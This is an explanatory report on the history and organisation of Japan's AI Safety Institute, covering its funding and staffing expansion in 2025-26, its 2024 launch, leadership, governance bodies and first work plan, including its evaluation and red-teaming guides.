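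METI, which supervises IPA, agreed that AISI was too weak. In a January 2026 plan, it attributed AISI's inadequate work on safety and security to fragile staffing and funding since the institute's founding. Neither METI nor the Cabinet Office blamed IPA. But the trouble with the research institutes looks like a consequence of the original design, because an office inside a METI agency has no obvious authority over laboratories that belong to the education or communications ministry.

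### The attempt to rebuild AISI

The political push for a stronger institute came in December 2025. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on 12 December that an early draft of the government's first AI Basic Plan proposed to "immediately" double the institute's staff from about 30. The plan sets the direction of AI policy under the 2025 AI law, and the cabinet adopted the final version on 23 December, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*.

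Between those dates, on 19 December, the LDP issued its urgent proposal, using the British institute as the benchmark. The party wanted AISI to rely on other public agencies and private firms for pre-release testing at first, and later to do the testing itself. It wanted AISI to grow to 60 people as soon as possible, with secondees from every ministry, and to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. The party also asked for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor and for regular grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI.

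On the same day, Sanae Takaichi, who had been science minister in 2023 and was now prime minister, went further and told her ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 set lower targets of 60 people in the fiscal year to March 2027 and 100 within about three years.

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 contained ¥8.8 billion for strengthening AISI, more than twenty times the figure for the year before. It was to fund evaluation methods, computing power, a dedicated test environment, and research at AIST on robots that work alongside people. On 30 January 2026 the Cabinet Office transferred the money to METI, which would then pass it to IPA. Any higher salaries also had to go through METI and IPA, whose pay rules needed changing.

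The Cabinet Office asked ministries for 13 secondees, although the number was not yet final. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three on AI security and national security. AISI was also hiring engineers, mainly researchers. This was a clear change from the organisation Hiramoto had described in December 2024.

AISI's legal powers changed less, as the April plan did not give it the power to demand a model, block a release or fine a company. AISI would test frontier models for misuse, starting with new products from companies that had signed cooperation agreements, and give technical help with government investigations under the AI law. Anthropic had signed an agreement in October 2025 that covered sharing information and developing tests, but the Cabinet Office's summary does not mention a right to see models before release.

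In June 2026 the government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan, about six months after the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* linked the revision to fears of cyber attacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and reported that Japan wanted closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. This made it more urgent for AISI to be able to test models, and made the security expertise that IPA had offered in 2024 more relevant.

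None of these proposals would move AISI out of IPA, including the LDP's, which sought to change AISI's size, pay, funding and supervision. The secretariat was still at IPA on 1 July 2026, according to slides by AISI Japan. It is not clear whether the staff had reached 60 by the end of the year. As of April, officials were still considering how the Cabinet Office might become a joint supervisor.

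## The launch and the first work plan, January to March 2024

Kishida had aimed to open the institute in January 2024, but it opened on 14 February. METI, the Cabinet Office and IPA did not explain the delay in their joint release that day, and no official reason is known. Finding a director outside the civil service may have taken time, but this is a guess.

The delay does not seem to have done much harm. The American institute was still being set up too, and the US government had named its leader only a week earlier. Some of AISI's work had also begun before the institute existed. According to the status report by the Japan AI Safety Institute, a comparison of Japanese and American guidance on AI started in January.

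### Three provisional tasks

METI's text of the release lists three main responsibilities for AISI and marks them as provisional. AISI would research criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety, examine evaluation methods, and work with similar institutes abroad, such as those in the United States and Britain.

Slides that the Cabinet Office and AISI Japan prepared later that month clarify the difference between the first two tasks. The first task was about what to check, and included surveys of existing standards, checking tools and techniques against disinformation, the drafting of guidance, and some thought about a test environment. The second was about how companies and others would use those criteria in practice, which AISI was to discuss with industry and universities.

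### Two lists of participants

METI's release lists nine participating ministries and agencies, while the Cabinet Office's slides list ten, only because they count the Cabinet Secretariat differently. METI counts the Secretariat, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, as one participant. The slides list the two parts of it that were involved, the National Security Secretariat and the government's cybersecurity centre.

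Both documents list four public research or technical bodies, three of which are the same. The fourth is IPA in METI's list and RIKEN in the slides, which presumably omit IPA because it was the host. METI did not explain why it left out RIKEN, but it described its list as the "main" participants, so the omission may mean nothing. The founding rules of the liaison council, dated 29 February, include all five bodies, and RIKEN's president attended the council's first meeting that day.

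The ministries for health, agriculture and transport had joined by April 2025. AISI then counted 12 ministries and agencies, not 13, because it had started to count the Cabinet Secretariat only once, as METI had.

### The director and the secretary general

Akiko Murakami, the first director, came from the insurance company Sompo Japan, where she was chief digital officer. She had joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and worked on natural language processing. She moved to software development at IBM in 2016 and to Sompo in 2021. She was also a visiting lecturer at Kyoto University's disaster prevention institute.

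Murakami told the liaison council that she would stay at Sompo while running AISI, and that the company had that day announced a new post for her in charge of data, starting in April. In her view, she brought experience of AI as a researcher, a developer and a user. She was still director in July 2026, according to slides by AISI Japan, and by then was also group chief data officer of Sompo's parent company.

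AISI's director was part-time and had another demanding job at a private company, while the new organisation still had everything to set up. Her outside job would be a more serious problem at a regulator, which might have to rule on her employer or its suppliers, but AISI could not approve or punish anyone.

The secretary general, Kenji Hiramoto, also headed IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, because the organisation chart gave the post to whoever held that job. Hiramoto started his career at the IT company NTT Data in 1990 and advised the government's chief information officer from 2012, between his time at METI and at the Digital Agency. He knew the ministries well, which was useful in an organisation that depended on them. The July 2026 slides list him as a deputy director and Suguru Nishimura, who came from the communications ministry, as secretary general.

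### Who set policy and who did the work

The liaison council was at the top of the February 2024 chart. Its members were mostly bureau chiefs and other senior officials from the ministries, the heads of the five public bodies, and Murakami. The Cabinet Office acted as its secretariat. The council was to agree on the government's AI safety policy and pass it to AISI, which would report back on its plans and results.

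The government expected the council to meet two or three times a year. It met in February and June 2024, and then not until 26 March 2025, according to the minutes of that third meeting. With a nine-month gap between the second and third meetings, the council could set a general direction but could hardly supervise the work.

A steering committee inside AISI made more regular decisions. Murakami chaired it, and it was supposed to meet every month. Its other members were section chiefs from the ministries and representatives of the partner research bodies. The committee handled important operational matters and could set up subcommittees on particular subjects, with companies and outside experts as members.

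The daily work fell to five teams in the Digital Infrastructure Center:

- The strategy and planning team coordinated the whole, ran the website and handled foreign contacts.
- The technology team carried out surveys and studied red teaming.
- The framework team worked on safety criteria and on evaluation based on the AI Guidelines for Business, which were still a draft.
- The standards team followed international standards.
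- The security team was to study techniques against disinformation.

In slides from June, AISI Japan moved work on disinformation from the security team to the technology team, and made the security team responsible for protecting AI systems and using AI against security incidents. These duties fit the team's name and IPA's expertise better. AISI later added a sixth team to promote practical use. By July 2026 it had replaced the teams with three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification, but kept the council and the steering committee.

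The last part of the design was a partnership with the research institutes. A partner could register one of its own projects with AISI, which would publicise it as part of a single Japanese effort. Under the June plan, the partner and AISI would both get credit. Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025) quotes the agreement of August 2024, which applies only "within the scope agreed upon" between AISI and each partner, so AISI could ask an institute for help but could not assign it work.

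AISI's freedom to deal with foreign bodies was also limited. A note to the February slides required it to consult the ministries first and report the results to them quickly, so that its contacts matched government policy.

### The meeting of 29 February

The liaison council held its first meeting, which lasted 35 minutes, on the evening of 29 February. Sanae Takaichi, the science minister, told the ministries and institutes that AISI had a wide range of work to do and could not produce good results without their help. According to the minutes, she asked them to discuss policy, share knowledge and, specifically, provide staff.

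Murakami said she wanted to learn from the countries that were ahead and put the lessons into AISI's guidelines. She also wanted AISI to support Japanese AI companies competing abroad. In June, according to the minutes, she told the council's second meeting that exaggerated fear of AI was itself a risk because it could stop people from using the technology.

The ministries and institutes then discussed how they might cooperate and contribute. The minutes summarise this discussion in one sentence, which names no ministry and gives no staff numbers, so they don't show whether anyone made a firm offer.

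Takaichi's request had little effect for almost two years. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), Japan AISI's slides from January of that year, reported that three ministries had seconded staff. AISI had about 20 full-time people and wanted around 25 secondees, including some from every participating ministry, to handle budgets, procurement and relations with other governments as well as technical work. Twelve ministries and agencies were taking part in AISI by then, but most of them only sent officials to its meetings.

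### The work plan

The slides for the February meeting include a work plan with target dates. The table shows the plan's four main products, with the publication dates that AISI gave later.

| Product | Teams | Target | First published | Latest version in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese translation of the US AI Risk Management Framework | Framework, standards | End of March 2024 | 4 July 2024 | No revision known |
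| Mapping of that framework to the AI Guidelines for Business | Framework, standards | End of May 2024 | 30 April 2024 (part 1), 18 September 2024 (part 2) | No revision known |
| Criteria for evaluating safety | Planning, framework | July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | Version 1.20, 7 July 2026 |
| Draft red teaming procedure | Technology | August 2024 | 25 September 2024 | Version 1.10, 31 March 2025 |

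AISI delivered all four products within eight months of opening, although only the first part of the mapping was on time. This is a respectable record for an organisation that still had only about 30 people, including part-timers, in January 2025. But the plan was modest, since every product was a document and two of the four were about an existing American text.

The plan also set AISI smaller tasks, including talking to the heads of the American and British institutes in March, settling its programme of surveys in April, and having a policy on international cooperation by May. The earliest event in AISI's later list of major international meetings is a panel with the two institutes at Stanford University on 16 April, so the talks may have been a few weeks late.

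Another page of the same slides describes a consortium of more than 200 organisations that the American institute had launched on 8 February. One of its five working groups would prepare ways to test whether AI had dangerous abilities, for example in chemical or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks or copying itself. AISI's plan had counterparts to the American work on risk management and red teaming, but no product on dangerous abilities.

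#### The American framework

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide by NIST to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Translating it was the simplest item in the plan, yet the translation came out about three months late. The likely cause is that AISI had the US government, including the Commerce and State departments, check the translation so that both countries would interpret the text the same way. The translation of a companion document, Japan AISI's *NIST AI リスクマネジメントフレームワークプレイブック* (2024), is dated 19 April, which suggests that the translators had done much of their work by then. NIST also lists the Japanese framework among its own publications, as Tabassi's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2024), dated 1 August.

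The mapping, which AISI calls a crosswalk, matches terms and ideas in the American framework with those in the Japanese guidelines. Singapore's testing scheme and several international standards already had crosswalks to the American framework, so a Japanese company could go from a point in the Japanese guidelines to its American equivalent, and from there to the matching point in Singapore's scheme.

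The January start helped the first part come out a month early. It appeared 11 days after the ministries published the final guidelines and two months before the Japanese translation of the framework it covered. AISI began the second part on 1 May and planned to publish it in August, but finished it in September.

The Japanese side of both parts is now out of date because the ministries have revised the guidelines several times since September 2024. AISI's evaluation guide of July 2026 refers to version 1.2. A company that relies on the crosswalks has to check for itself whether the passages still match.

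#### The two guides

The evaluation criteria became the Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in mid-September 2024. The guide is for companies that develop or provide AI systems. It sets out ten aspects of safety, with examples of risks and things to check, and advises on who should do an evaluation and when.

In its June slides, AISI described how it planned to write both this guide and the one on red teaming. Staff would compare Japanese and foreign frameworks, extract the items on evaluation, and survey companies that sold testing services. This was a sensible method for an institute without a laboratory, and it made the guides consistent with foreign practice. However, the first editions would only compile existing knowledge about testing and would include no findings from AISI's own tests.

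AISI revised the evaluation guide on 28 March 2025, adding material on models that handle images and other media as well as text. Version 1.20 covers AI agents, which make decisions by themselves and act through other systems, according to AISI's page for the guide.

The plan had promised only a draft of the red teaming guide, and the first edition came out less than four weeks after the deadline. The guide, summarised in Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド（第1.00版）概要* (2024), explains how to organise an exercise, plan and carry out attacks, and turn the results into improvements.

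Companies needed more detail than this to run an exercise themselves. For version 1.10 of its red teaming guide, AISI red-teamed a prototype that looked up documents before answering questions, and published the steps and the resulting paperwork, according to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド(第1.10版)の公開*. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) says the aim was a procedure companies could repeat. AISI has since revised its evaluation guide for AI agents, but it has not announced a newer version of the red teaming guide.
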